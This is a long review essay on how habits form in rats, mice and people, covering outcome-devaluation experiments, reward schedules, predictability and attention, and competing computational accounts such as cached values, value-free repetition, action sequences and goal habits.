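A weak devaluation can make behavior look habitual when it isn't, however large the sample is. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that this happened in experiments on people that used food as the reward, partly because experimenters can't make participants eat until they no longer want the food. The study used money instead and found no difference in habits between shorter and longer training. Because it tested people with a particular procedure, it doesn't overturn the results with rats, many of which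 include direct evidence that the animals refused the food.

The case for a habit is stronger if rats show something a habit should produce, as well as the missing effect of devaluation. If a signal directly evokes a response, it should evoke that particular response and not just pressing in general. Turner and Balleine could test this because they used two levers. Rats that had come to reject sucrose still pressed mainly the lever that matched the signal, about as selectively as the control rats. General confusion would not produce such accurate choices. A goal-directed rat would also choose the matching lever, but it should have pressed less once it no longer wanted the sucrose.

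## When extended training does not produce a habit

Adams's heavily trained rats kept pressing for sucrose that they had learned to reject. Other rats trained for much longer still pressed less once they stopped wanting the food. Repetition alone therefore can't explain habits, and psychologists have looked for something else that changes as an animal practises.

### Rats that stayed goal-directed

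Colwill and Rescorla (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, trained rats extensively on two responses that each earned a different food. The rats still made a response less often when its food lost its value. In 1988 the same researchers reported that associations between responses and foods influence behaviour more as training goes on, which is the opposite of what Adams's results suggest.

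Adams's rats worked for only one food, so they never had to compare what two responses earned. A rat choosing between two foods has a reason to keep track of which response earns which food. Turner and Balleine trained rats on two levers, but both levers earned the same sucrose pellets, and both responses became habits. Having two foods may therefore matter more than having two levers.

Rats can also stay goal-directed when trained with a single food. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity in an action sequence task* (2019), Garr and Delamater trained 55 rats on two levers that slid into the chamber at the start of each trial and out after two presses. Only pressing the left lever and then the right earned a pellet. About half the rats trained for 20 days and the rest for 60. Rats could earn 50 pellets a day, so those trained for 60 days could have earned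 up to 3,000 each.

By the end, the rats with 60 days of practice got the sequence right more often than the other group, and the time they took to start it varied less. But both groups performed the sequence less often after eating their fill of the pellets they had worked for than after eating their fill of a different kind.

After 20 days of training, devaluation also made the rats slower to begin the sequence, and after 60 days it made them slower to finish it. Garr and Delamater infer that goal-directed control moves from the start of a sequence to its end. This inference is less certain than their main result because it rests on each group showing a statistically significant delay in only one of the two measures.

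Some apparent habits may reflect outdated values, as in Balleine's experiment with rats that had only ever eaten the food while hungry. Follow-up experiments published in 1995 varied the amount of training. After moderate training, a few meals of pellets while the rats were not hungry reduced later pressing. After longer training, the same meals made no difference, so the pressing looked like a habit.

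A second experiment traced this resistance to the number of pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, not to how much they had practised pressing. In a third, the experimenters gave overtrained rats more pellets when they weren't hungry, and the rats then pressed less. The overtrained rats had still been pressing for the food, but they needed more experience to learn that it was worth less when they weren't hungry. This doesn't explain the results of the experiments with illness, because those rats had already learned to refuse the food before the test.

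Conversely, a habit can unexpectedly form in a situation that usually prevents one. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, Vandaele, Guillem and Ahmed (2020) let 20 rats choose between a lever that gave them water sweetened with saccharin and a lever that gave them cocaine through a tube into a vein. The rats chose saccharin about three-quarters of the time. The experimenters then gave half the rats free saccharin for 30 minutes and the other half plain water, and tested both groups with neither reward available. The two groups pressed the saccharin lever about equally.

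The experimenters later paired saccharin with illness, which cut the rats' intake from about 27 millilitres to 4. Again, pressing for saccharin did not detectably fall. Each group had only ten rats, so the experimenters could have missed a moderate effect, but both kinds of devaluation gave the same result.

The rats had earned saccharin at most 300 times before the choice sessions began, and could earn it about ten times in each session. They formed a habit with far less practice than Garr and Delamater's rats had. Vandaele and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which they first proposed to explain why thirsty rats kept choosing water over cocaine after drinking their fill. An animal can choose a clearly better reward every time without comparing the two, but has to think about what each response will bring when the rewards are close in value, as the sucrose solution and food pellets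 were in some earlier experiments.

### When pressing faster earns more

In 1985 Dickinson argued that the amount of training matters only indirectly. In his account, an animal stays goal-directed as long as it experiences its reward rate rising and falling with its response rate. It forms a habit when it no longer experiences that correlation.

The strength of the correlation depends partly on the schedule. If a ratio schedule rewards one press in 20 on average, a rat that presses b times a minute earns an average of b/20 pellets per minute. On an interval schedule, a new pellet might become available an average of 30 seconds after the rat collects the previous one, and the rat must then press once to get it. If the rat presses b times a minute at irregular moments, that press comes an average of 60/b seconds after the pellet becomes available, so the rat earns 60 / (30 + 60/b) pellets per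 minute.

| Presses per minute | Pellets per minute on the ratio schedule | Pellets per minute on the interval schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 60 | 3.00 | 1.94 |

A rat that speeds up from 20 presses a minute to 60 gets three times as many pellets on the ratio schedule. On the interval schedule it gets only about 6% more, which it would hardly notice because the pellets come at irregular times. Dickinson reports that a schedule with a weak correlation between press rate and reward rate favours habits even after limited training.

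Long practice can also hide the correlation between response rate and reward rate on a ratio schedule. A rat that presses 60 times a minute in every session always gets three pellets a minute. It would get less food if it slowed down, but it never does, so it never experiences the loss. That could explain why Adams found habits in overtrained rats on ratio schedules.

The theory can also explain Colwill and Rescorla's result, and Perez and Dickinson include the persistence of goal-directed control among the effects their model covers. While a rat pulls a chain, it isn't pressing the lever, so the food that the lever earns stops coming. Each switch between the two responses therefore gives the rat fresh experience of the correlation between response and food, however steady its overall routine. If both responses earn the same food, that food keeps coming after a switch, so the correlation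 for each response is weaker, which fits the habits that Turner and Balleine found.

People do seem to pick up the correlation. *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate and reward rate* compared ratio and interval schedules, matched first for the chance of reward per response and then for the number of rewards over time. People responded more on the ratio schedule in both comparisons. This shows what drives people to respond quickly, but it doesn't show what makes them form habits.

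Fixed-interval schedules are a problem for the theory. The delay before the next pellet is the same every time on a fixed-interval schedule but unpredictable on a variable-interval schedule. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* points out that response rate and reward have the same overall relationship on both, so the theory predicts that they should produce habits equally readily. The paper cites a mouse experiment by De Russo and colleagues as evidence against this prediction. According to *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats*, fixed-interval training produces habits less readily than variable-interval training.

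Bouton notes that surprisingly few experiments have tested whether a fading correlation turns actions into habits during long practice. Results from his own laboratory suggest a different explanation.

### When the reward becomes predictable

Everyday habits often have a trigger, such as the end of a meal for a smoker. Thrailkill, Trask and colleagues (2018), in *Stimulus Control of Actions and Habits*, built a trigger into the rats' training. Pressing earned pellets on a 30-second interval schedule while a 30-second tone was on, and earned nothing when it was off. The rats learned to press quickly during the tone and rarely at other times.

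Devaluation reduced the rats' pressing after 4, 22 and even 66 sessions. Bouton counts roughly 1,054 rewarded presses in those 66 sessions, nearly three times the number that can produce a habit when rats can press throughout a session.

The rate correlation could explain this, because pressing and pellets both started with the tone and stopped with it. But Thrailkill and colleagues also noticed that the average wait for a pellet was as long as the tone, so about half the tones ended before the rat could earn anything. When they lengthened the tone to eight minutes, long enough for about 16 pellets, extended training did produce a habit.

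An eight-minute tone differs from a 30-second one in other ways, and is more like the chamber itself, which is always present while the rat presses. The experimenters therefore returned to the 30-second tone and compared two groups that earned pellets at the same rate. One group could earn a pellet during every tone. The other could earn pellets during only half the tones, but sometimes earned several during one tone.

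Devaluation had no effect on rats that had earned a pellet in every tone, but it reduced pressing in rats that had earned pellets in half of the tones. Both groups had the same number of rewarded presses, so the amount of practice can't explain the difference. The rate correlation can't easily explain it either, because both groups pressed mainly during the tone, and food accompanied pressing more reliably in the group that formed the habit.

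Thrailkill and colleagues propose that habits develop when the reward becomes predictable, because the animal then pays less attention to what it is doing. They borrow the idea from Pearce and Hall's theory of Pavlovian learning, in which an animal pays attention to a cue as long as what follows is still surprising.

The size of the prediction error in the error-correction rule is a rough measure of surprise. With training, the error shrinks to 0 if food follows every tone, but if food follows only half the tones, it stays at about 0.5 whether or not food comes, however long training continues. Pearce and Hall's theory concerns attention to the tone, and Bouton's group extends it to the rat's attention to its own pressing. This extension is still a hypothesis because the experiments measured pressing, not attention.

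Further experiments have found the same difference between the two groups. Bouton describes two that used six-second tones and let rats earn pellets much faster. In one, the experimenters added tones without food between the rewarded ones. In the other, they kept the tone spacing the same and removed the food from half of the tones. In the combined results, rats formed a habit when every tone brought food and stayed goal-directed when only half did.

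Levers that slide into the chamber are an exception. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever's insertion was the signal to press, and the fifth press earned a pellet. Rats formed habits even though this is a ratio schedule, on which pressing faster brings each pellet sooner. This result is hard to reconcile with Dickinson's theory. But rats also formed a habit when Bouton's group rewarded them after only half the lever insertions, which the predictability theory has trouble explaining.

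Bouton suggests that the lever is such a noticeable signal that trials without food do little to weaken the rat's expectation, but he acknowledges that this isn't fully understood. The suggestion also doesn't explain why Garr and Delamater's rats stayed goal-directed after 60 days, even though their levers slid in at the start of every trial. Having to make two presses in the right order may have kept the rats' attention on their actions, but nobody measured their attention.

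Fixed intervals raise a similar difficulty. Habits don't form more easily on them than on variable schedules, though they ought to, because the food comes at a more predictable time. *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats* argues that a rat has to keep attending to judge when a fixed delay is over. Rats trained with a fixed 60-second delay did form a habit when the experimenters added cues that made the delay less demanding to time but left the food just as certain.

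This suggests that attention matters more directly than predictability, which would be only one of the things that reduce attention. The theory would then be harder to refute, because if attention can lapse for many reasons, almost any habit will fit unless experimenters measure attention separately from the habit. Neither predictability nor the rate correlation explains all the results with rats. Predictability still explains the comparison between tones better, while the rate correlation explains more clearly why rats stay goal-directed when they have two foods to work for.

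### Overtraining in people

Researchers have found it much harder to produce habits in people by giving them more practice. Tricomi and colleagues reported the first apparent success in 2009. For either one day or three, their 31 participants saw abstract patterns on a screen and pressed keys to earn two snack foods. Participants then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them. In the test, those with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing.

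de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, made five attempts to get an effect of this kind, and all five failed. Two of the experiments used Tricomi's task. In another, students pressed a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the wrist, after either 6 practice trials or 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, told the students that shocks there had ended, and checked whether they still pressed the pedal that used to prevent them. Extra practice did not make them more likely to.

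Even the longer version of that training took only one day and included just 33 trials with each signal, whereas rats practice for weeks. But the failures with Tricomi's own task are harder to attribute to too little training, since the original result came from the same task. Tricomi's groups had 16 and 15 people, and de Wit and colleagues aimed for at least 24 in each of theirs. Alternatively, Bouton suggests that people did form habits, but some unidentified feature of the procedure switched them back to goal-directed control.

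Pool and colleagues followed in 2022 with an experiment at several sites. In their planned analysis, people trained for one day and people trained for three reduced their responses to the devalued food by similar amounts. Gera and colleagues then repeated the task with participants in a brain scanner, as in Tricomi's original, in case the stress of being scanned had contributed to the habits found there. They got almost the same result as Pool's group.

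Both teams then looked at individuals and found that most people in each training condition hadn't adjusted their responses at all after devaluation. A minority produced most of the average drop in responding. Pool and colleagues suggested that the task creates habits so effectively that one day is enough for many people, so two more days add little. They also found that people who reported more stress persisted more after devaluation.

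*The evaluation of devaluation*, by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, gives another explanation, that many of these people still wanted the food. Someone who has eaten a snack until it loses its appeal may still want to earn more to eat later. Participants may also have stopped eating early to finish the session or to avoid looking greedy, or pressed the keys because there was nothing else to do. A fall in the group's average rating of the food doesn't show that it lost its value for each person.

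In Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' own experiment, one of the two outcomes began to cost participants money after training, while the other still paid. The researchers analysed data from 107 students, 55 with one day of training and 52 with three, which gave them a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of extra training. They found no effect, and this time most people adjusted their responses.

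People who kept responding for the devalued outcome tended to be those for whom the devaluation had worked least well, including some who had misunderstood it. The researchers reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's experiments and found that persistence there also depended on how well the devaluation had worked. They did not find the link with stress.

This is good evidence that not everyone who persists is acting out of habit, but weaker evidence that habit played no part in the persistence. Someone who strongly dislikes an outcome has more reason to override a habit than someone who dislikes it only a little, so weak devaluation could be associated with persistence even among people who have habits. The reanalysis and the finding about misunderstood instructions also came from analyses the researchers hadn't planned in advance.

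Vázquez-Millán and colleagues themselves believe practice can create habits in people. They think people can usually stop themselves from acting on a habit if they have enough time, so an experiment has to make stopping difficult. Hardwick and colleagues did this in 2019 by controlling how much time participants had to prepare each response. Participants fell back on the habitual response when forced to respond quickly, but responded in a goal-directed way when they had longer.

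So a practised response can probably remain ready for use even when behaviour at normal speed looks entirely goal-directed. This persistence differs from that of Adams's rats, which kept pressing even though they had plenty of time, whereas these people made the old response only when they had too little time to replace it.

A simpler task may also reveal habits. Thrailkill, Elste and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Direction and Habit in Human and Nonhuman Behavioral Sequences (Behavior Chains)*, trained rats and people on chains of two responses. Each response had its own signal, and only the completed chain earned the reward. The experimenters then had them perform the second response alone, without reward, which normally makes an animal less willing to perform the first. In rats, this reduced the first response after moderate training but not after extended training.

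People who had learned three chains performed the first response less often when the second response no longer earned a reward, however much they had practised. People who had learned only one chain stopped making this adjustment after extended training. The pattern resembles the one in rats, where working for two different foods seems to hinder habit formation. But the two human results came from separate experiments, and the experimenters removed the reward from the second response without making the reward itself unwanted. Whether the first response counts as a habit therefore depends on how similar one considers this test to be to devaluation.

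## What an animal stores when it forms a habit

A devaluation test can show that a rat's pressing doesn't depend on how much it values sucrose now, but the test can't show what the pressing depends on instead. Psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed at least five explanations, and they disagree about whether an animal stores any value as part of a habit.

Suppose a rat has earned one sucrose pellet for every lever press, and each pellet is worth 1 to it. An experimenter removes the lever and makes sucrose sickening to the rat, until a pellet is worth −1. The experimenter then returns the lever, but pressing it now produces nothing.

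A planning rat predicts what pressing the lever will produce and how much it wants that result. It expects a pellet, which is now worth −1, so the value it assigns to pressing drops from 1 to −1 before it touches the lever again. A habitual rat keeps pressing despite the change in the pellet's value.

### A bond between the lever and the press

In Thorndike's theory, the rat stores only a link from the chamber and the lever to the act of pressing. If pellets have strengthened the link to 1, its strength is still 1 after devaluation, because nothing connects the link to sucrose.

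The theory's central idea doesn't specify how ten unrewarded presses would affect the link. If only rewards change the link, it stays at 1 and the rat should press indefinitely. Rats eventually stop, so a stimulus-response theorist has to add that a response weakens when no reward follows it.

Drummond and Niv (2024) contrast this theory with that of the psychologist Edward Tolman, who thought animals learn which action produces which outcome. If Tolman was right, a rat should press less when it stops wanting the food or when pressing stops producing it. A rat that had learned only a stimulus-response link would have no reason to react immediately to either change.

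### A stored value for pressing

The rat might instead have a number for how good pressing has been. In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, applied this idea to habits. They took it from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a program can learn from reward. The number is a cached value. If Q is the value of pressing, r the reward that follows a press and α the learning rate, then after each press:

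Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

This is the error-correction rule for a cue, applied to an action. Q stays at 1 during devaluation because the rat isn't pressing the lever. In the test, r is 0, and if α is 0.1, Q falls to 0.35 after ten unrewarded presses and 0.12 after twenty. If pressing produced the sickening pellets instead, r would be −1 and Q would fall below zero on the seventh press.

A rat that can both plan and look up cached values needs some way to choose between the two. Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain relies on whichever estimate is more certain. Early in training, planning gives the more certain estimate, because one new fact about the food immediately changes the estimate for every action that leads to it, whereas cached values change one step at a time. After long training, the cached values have incorporated what the rat has learned and become more certain, because looking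 them up avoids the small error that planning adds with each step the animal looks ahead.

In Daw and colleagues' simulations, control of lever pressing passed to the cached value with practice. The planner kept control of entering the food cup, which is one step closer to the food. It also kept control of pressing when the simulated rat had two actions that earned different foods, because the rat had less experience of each. The two-action result matches Colwill and Rescorla's findings in rats. The evidence for the food-cup result is weaker, because in the experiment that Daw and colleagues used, rats' cup entries fell significantly after devaluation only when the analysis pooled intact rats with brain-damaged ones.

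Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, kept the idea of a cached value but explained the shift from planning to habit by the time planning takes. They note that rats often pause at a maze junction and look one way then the other, and do so less with practice. If planning takes a time τ and the rat gets an average reward of R̄ per unit of time, it misses out on R̄τ of reward while it plans. Planning is worthwhile only if better estimates might lead the rat to a different choice that brings at least that much extra reward.

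In one simulation, a pellet's value dropped from 1 to −1 after either 40 or 240 training trials. After 40 trials, the simulated rat immediately cut its pressing to half of its choices, the same share as its other option. After 240 trials, it had stopped planning, and its pressing didn't drop sharply.

The two versions make different predictions about choices. According to Keramati and colleagues, a rat choosing between two equally good foods should keep planning however long it trains, because a small correction could reverse its preference, but a habit should be able to form when one option is clearly better. In the version by Daw and colleagues, the gap between the options makes no difference. Vandaele and colleagues' rats strongly preferred saccharin to cocaine and soon stopped responding to saccharin's devaluation, which fits Keramati and colleagues' time-based version better.

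### Repetition without value

In 2019 Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed that a habit is a tendency to repeat what one has done before in the same situation, whether or not it paid. The idea has a long history. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* connects it with the old "law of exercise", which held that responses become more likely through repetition regardless of reward. Let H be the strength of the tendency, and let a be 1 when the rat presses and 0 when it does something else:

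H ← H + α(a − H)

This equation has no r, so devaluation doesn't change H. After long training H is close to 1, say 0.95. Ten more presses raise it to 0.98, even though they are unrewarded. H falls only when the rat does something else, and ten such occasions would bring it down to 0.33.

A rat with nothing but H would repeat anything it happened to start doing and could never learn to work for food, so the proposal needs a second process that responds to reward. This process gets the rat to start pressing, and H then builds up as the rat keeps pressing. In extinction, the second process gradually draws the rat towards other activities, and H falls each time the rat doesn't press.

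Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, found signs of such a tendency in people. The analysis covered 594 participants in seven data sets. In most of the experiments, people learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture, with two to six pictures to learn at once. Each picture had two wrong keys, and someone learning the value of each key should avoid the wrong one they had already tried more often.

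With few pictures, people avoided repeating their earlier mistakes. With six, they no longer did so in four of the five data sets that included that many. Late in learning, participants in two data sets even tended to repeat their mistakes. Collins concluded that people were combining a quick but limited working memory, which used the feedback, with a slower process that strengthened the link between picture and key whether the answer was right or wrong.

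In simulations, the slow process performed at chance by itself. Once working memory guided enough choices to the right answer, the slow process strengthened those choices, which researchers could mistake for learning their values. But participants saw each picture only 10 to 15 times, and no outcome was devalued, so the result applies more to early learning than to the effects of overtraining. Collins also accepts that value learning may occur alongside the other two processes.

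Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for the term a − H in the brains of mice. The mice heard a burst of tones and went to a port on the left or right depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. In the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, dopamine release accompanied the movement and became smaller as the mice learned which way they would go. The release grew again when an unfamiliar sound replaced a familiar one, but it did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than usual.

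The experimenters then triggered dopamine release there while the mice were choosing. Over a session, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice after that kind of sound. Triggering the release when the outcome arrived did not have this effect. This result is much stronger evidence than a good statistical fit because it shows that the signal can cause repetition.

Silencing cells in this region early in training hardly affected the mice's choices, but the effect grew once they were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time. Control seemed to pass to the region after the mice had learned which choices were rewarded. Greenstreet and colleagues also cite research on the matching region in primates, where links between stimuli and actions lasted more than 100 days without reinforcement. They didn't devalue the reward in their experiments, though, and lever-press habits usually depend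 on a different part of the striatum, so the link between these choices and the behavior of Adams's rats is still a proposal.

### A sequence that runs as one unit

In 2012 Dezfouli and Balleine argued in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning* that habits are sequences of actions, like typing a familiar password without deciding on each key separately. In their account, the animal still plans, but it chooses a whole sequence, and each action in it follows from the one before.

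A sequence saves time but prevents the animal from adjusting partway through. Dezfouli and Balleine suggest that it forms when the time saved is worth more than the reward lost to mistakes. In one of their simulations, a planned choice took 400 milliseconds and the next step of a sequence took 100, so the time saved, τ, was 0.3 seconds. A rat that earns a pellet every ten seconds has an average reward rate, R̄, of 0.1 pellets per second, so the time saved is worth R̄τ, or 0.03 pellets. If the rat loses an average of 0.01 pellets to mistakes, the sequence is worth keeping.

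In this account of lever pressing, the sequence is to check the food cup and then press. After devaluation, the rat still presses because it has just checked the cup, without considering the outcome. While the sequence is running, the rat doesn't update its estimate of how much reward its mistakes lose, but its average reward, R̄, falls. Suppose each unrewarded run lowers R̄ by a tenth. The saving is still worth slightly more than 0.01 pellets after ten runs, and slightly less after eleven. The sequence then breaks up, and the rat considers pressing as a separate action and estimates its value as −1.

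A cached value would decline gradually, whereas here the rat should press as usual and then abruptly stop. Keramati and colleagues' simulations also predict a delayed return to planning. Dezfouli and Balleine note that this delay is hard to observe, because extinction suppresses pressing so strongly that a change in what controls it would be barely noticeable.

Animals do perform learned sequences in other kinds of behaviour. In one experiment that Dezfouli and Balleine describe, monkeys learned to push three buttons in a fixed order as each one lit up. When the experimenters moved the third light to a different button, the monkeys kept pushing the old one for a trial or two. A bond between the light and the push can't explain this, because the old button was no longer lit.

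They also cite experiments in which rats learned to turn right in a maze for food. When experimenters rotated the maze by 180 degrees, moderately trained rats turned left, towards where the food had been, but overtrained rats still turned right. This is weaker evidence for sequences, because a simple link between reaching the junction and turning right would produce the same result.

Whole sequences can remain goal-directed. Ostlund and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions in one order for one food and in the reverse order for another. After one food lost its value, the rats less often performed the sequence that had earned it, even though they received no food during the test. Dezfouli and Balleine's theory predicts this because it assumes that the rat still plans which sequence to begin.

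But the same result exposes a weakness in the theory's explanation of habits. If the rat learned a sequence of pressing and then checking the cup, the sequence would end with food, and devaluing the food should immediately make the rat perform it less. The theory can explain a habit only if the sequence starts with checking the cup. It isn't obvious why rats would divide a continuous cycle of pressing and checking at that point.

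### Value in the cues around the lever

The click of a pellet dispenser comes just before food every time, so it may well be a conditioned reinforcer. Daw and colleagues took results like those of Parkinson and colleagues as a sign that animals cache a value for such a cue, and that this value survives when the food is devalued. If pressing the lever still produces the click in a devaluation test, a rat might press for the click, and its pressing would look like a habit.

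This idea is closer to the cached-value account than it may seem. In the full version of the caching rule, the value of an action moves towards the reward plus the stored value of the next situation. A press gains value because it leads to the click, which has value because it leads to food.

The click could therefore slow the decline of a habit considerably. Suppose the values of the press and the click both start at 1, α is 0.1, and each press in the test produces the click but no food. After ten presses, the value of the click falls to 0.35, but the value of pressing is still 0.74, because it has been moving towards the click's earlier, higher values. Without the click, the value of pressing would be 0.35. An experimenter could measure this effect by testing some rats with the click and others without it.

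The cue account does poorly as a general explanation of overtraining. It requires cues to become more resistant to devaluation as training goes on. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, rats that tended to approach a lever signalling food were sensitive to devaluation only after extended training, the reverse of the pattern in Adams's rats. The effect was modest, but it does not support the cue account.

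Cues that come before an action can also encourage it. The review *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* concludes that this influence survives weak or partial devaluation, such as eating one's fill, but that strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupts it. This conclusion fits poorly with Colwill and Rescorla's finding that such cues still affected rats that had rejected the food. If the review is right, cues better explain habits that survive a large meal than habits that survive repeated illness.

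### What the accounts predict

| What the animal stores | Devaluation test | Extinction, with the food still wanted | A new context |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bond between lever and press | Pressing continues. | Pressing declines only if unrewarded responses weaken the bond. | Pressing falls, because some of the stimuli that evoke it are missing. |
| A cached value for pressing | Pressing continues at first, then declines as unrewarded presses lower the value. | Pressing declines gradually. | Pressing falls if the animal treats the place as a new situation with no stored value. |
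| A value-free tendency to repeat | Pressing continues. | Pressing continues until another process draws the animal away. | Pressing falls, because the animal has no history of pressing there. |
| A sequence | Pressing continues until the sequence breaks up, then drops suddenly. | The sequence continues until average reward has fallen far enough. | The animal may not start the sequence, but once started it should run on. |
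| Value in nearby cues | Pressing continues while it produces the cues. | Pressing declines as the cues appear without food. | Pressing depends on whether the cues are there too. |

All five accounts predict that pressing will survive devaluation at the start of the test, so showing that a behaviour is a habit in the usual sense doesn't help us choose between them. Changing the context doesn't help much either, because most of the accounts in the table are compatible with Thrailkill and Bouton's finding that heavily trained rats pressed less in a different chamber.

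Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay goal-directed even after overtraining, so habits seem to need that region. But Dezfouli and Balleine point out that animals also need it for practised sequences, and the effects of damage don't show whether the region normally holds values, bonds or sequences.

### Reversing what a press does

A more informative experiment keeps the food desirable and changes the effect of pressing the lever. Dezfouli and Balleine report one with 32 rats. Half had earned 120 deliveries of sucrose and half had earned 360. Sucrose then began to arrive every ten seconds without a press, but for some rats each press delayed it by another ten seconds. These rats could get the most sucrose by not pressing. The others received sucrose at the same times as these rats, whatever they did.

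Moderately trained rats learned to hold back when pressing delayed the sucrose, but overtrained rats pressed as much as rats whose pressing had no effect. Dezfouli and Balleine argue that this is a serious problem for cached values. Pressing brings no sucrose and pausing does, so both should produce large errors that quickly change the values.

They reject the reply that cached values become slow to change after long training, because slow learning can't explain why rats ignore devaluation. This seems too quick. Caching already explains that, whatever the learning rate, because the test gives the rats no new experience of the food. Slow learning has to explain only the failure to hold back. A cached value with a low learning rate would fit both results, but one that changed as quickly as in the worked example would not.

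Slow learning would then have to be compatible with how quickly overtrained rats stop pressing when pressing brings food they have rejected. According to the later review by Balleine and Dezfouli, they stop about as rapidly as rats with modest training. Damage to the brain network for goal-directed control weakens this response to rejected food, and animals may keep pressing even when that delivers food they won't eat. The quick change therefore seems to come from planning, so the habit itself could still change slowly.

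It is less clear why planning doesn't also stop the overtrained rats from pressing when pressing delays their sucrose. Perhaps a disgusting taste interrupts a routine but a ten-second wait doesn't. A value-free tendency to press would easily explain the result, because each press would help to sustain the next one even as it postponed the food.

Other experiments are harder for the value-free account to explain. Perez and Dickinson describe a 1983 experiment in which rats trained on ratio schedules stayed goal-directed while rats trained on interval schedules formed habits, though both groups earned food at the same rate. The ratio rats pressed faster, so their pressing should have been more habitual if repetition alone determined whether it became a habit. H may have been high in both groups, with the ratio schedule keeping planning strong enough to outweigh it, but then repetition doesn't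 explain the difference between the groups.

*Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports an experiment, with only five rats per group, in which rats working for sucrose became less sensitive to devaluation than rats working for grain pellets, although both groups had pressed about equally during training. Filling up on sucrose may not put a rat off it as thoroughly as filling up on grain. Still, if habit formation depended only on the number of presses, the type of food shouldn't matter.

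Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, tested the sequence account directly in people, who made one choice and then another. If habits are sequences, a habitual first choice should be followed by a habitual second choice, whereas if each choice has its own cached value, one could be habitual and the other planned. The results favoured sequences, at least for choices made in quick succession.

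Sequences and repetition may be parts of the same explanation. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* modelled habits in people as sequences that became stronger with each repetition, and found that repetition alone accounted for their strength. The result does not explain how such sequences begin.

### Habits of choosing a goal

All these accounts treat the habit as a particular response or series of responses. Someone who habitually exercises may run on one day, swim on another and look up a new gym when the old one closes. The movements vary, and finding the gym takes planning, but the choice to exercise is habitual. Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, call this a goal habit, an idea they take from Cushman and Morris.

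They tested it with 86 people who judged the colour, shape or direction of a field of moving shapes. A symbol on each trial showed which feature to judge. For each person, correct answers about one feature had an 85% chance of earning money, compared with 15% for the other two. The right key depended on the shapes, so nobody could do well just by repeating a movement.

After a six-minute break, participants did 192 more trials, knowing they could no longer earn anything. They were still slightly more accurate and about 2% faster under the rule that had paid well, but they were no worse at switching to the other rules. Reward had given that rule a lasting advantage without causing the rigidity expected of a habit.

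Calling this a goal habit may therefore claim too much. Participants followed whichever rule the symbol indicated rather than choosing one themselves, and the test came only minutes after the rewards ended. The experiment shows that reward can make a goal easier to carry out for a while afterwards, but not that people would keep choosing the goal if they no longer wanted what it led to.

The standard devaluation test can't distinguish a rat with a goal habit, such as pursuing sucrose, from a rat with only a habit of pressing the lever. An experimenter could tell them apart by disabling the lever and delivering sucrose pellets when the rat pulls a chain. The rat that habitually pursues sucrose should learn to pull the chain, though it might then leave the pellets uneaten, while the rat with only a pressing habit should have no interest in the chain.

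### Degree or kind

The choice between these accounts affects how we compare the rat that lost interest in a light with the rat that kept pressing for sucrose. If habits are cached values, both rats had stored a value, and the same rule changes both values.

The two rats would then differ only in how far the learned value had fallen. The light had appeared many times without food, so its value had already dropped. The value of pressing had not yet fallen when the devaluation test began, and a short test gave it little time to do so. With the same learning rate and the same number of unrewarded trials, the two values would fall to the same level. A habit might still last longer if its learning rate had dropped, but it would fade in the same way.

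If habits are value-free, the tendency to press (H) differs in kind from the value of the light (V). V moves towards how often food has recently followed the light, while H moves towards how often the rat has recently pressed. The absence of food produces an error that changes V but does not affect H. The tendency would therefore remain as long as the rat kept pressing, however long it went without food.

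*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* argues that learning cached values is a way of pursuing reward, and so doesn't capture the independence from outcomes that defines a habit. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, an editorial on the two approaches, stresses that both describe people as responding according to past rewards rather than their present goals.

The stimulus-response bond falls between the two. It contains no estimate of reward, but reward builds it, and in most workable versions the absence of reward weakens it. A sequence also contains no estimate of reward, but a fall in average reward can break it up. As Greenstreet and colleagues point out, even a value-free tendency usually originates in value, because animals mostly repeat things they first did for a reward.

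No single account yet fits all the evidence from rats. The overtrained rats that couldn't hold back are evidence against a cached value that changes quickly, and the comparison of ratio and interval schedules is evidence against repetition as the whole explanation. An animal may well store more than one of these things. The difference matters most to anyone trying to get rid of a habit, because removing the reward is enough to gradually lower a cached value, but a value-free tendency weakens only when the animal does something else.

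## What brings a habit to an end

The devaluation test shows only how a rat behaves when no sucrose arrives. In this test, an overtrained rat presses for sucrose it would refuse, but that is not enough to confirm the common belief that habits are unusually hard to stop.

### When the sucrose comes back

In 1980, two years before the experiments on overtraining, Adams described rats that had learned to press a lever for sucrose and then became ill after eating it. While pressing produced nothing, they pressed as much as rats that still liked sucrose. Once pressing produced sucrose again, the aversion markedly affected how much they pressed.

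The devaluation test requires a rat to combine two things it learned at different times: that pressing produces sucrose and that sucrose is now disgusting. In a reacquisition test, the rat only has to react to what each press produces.

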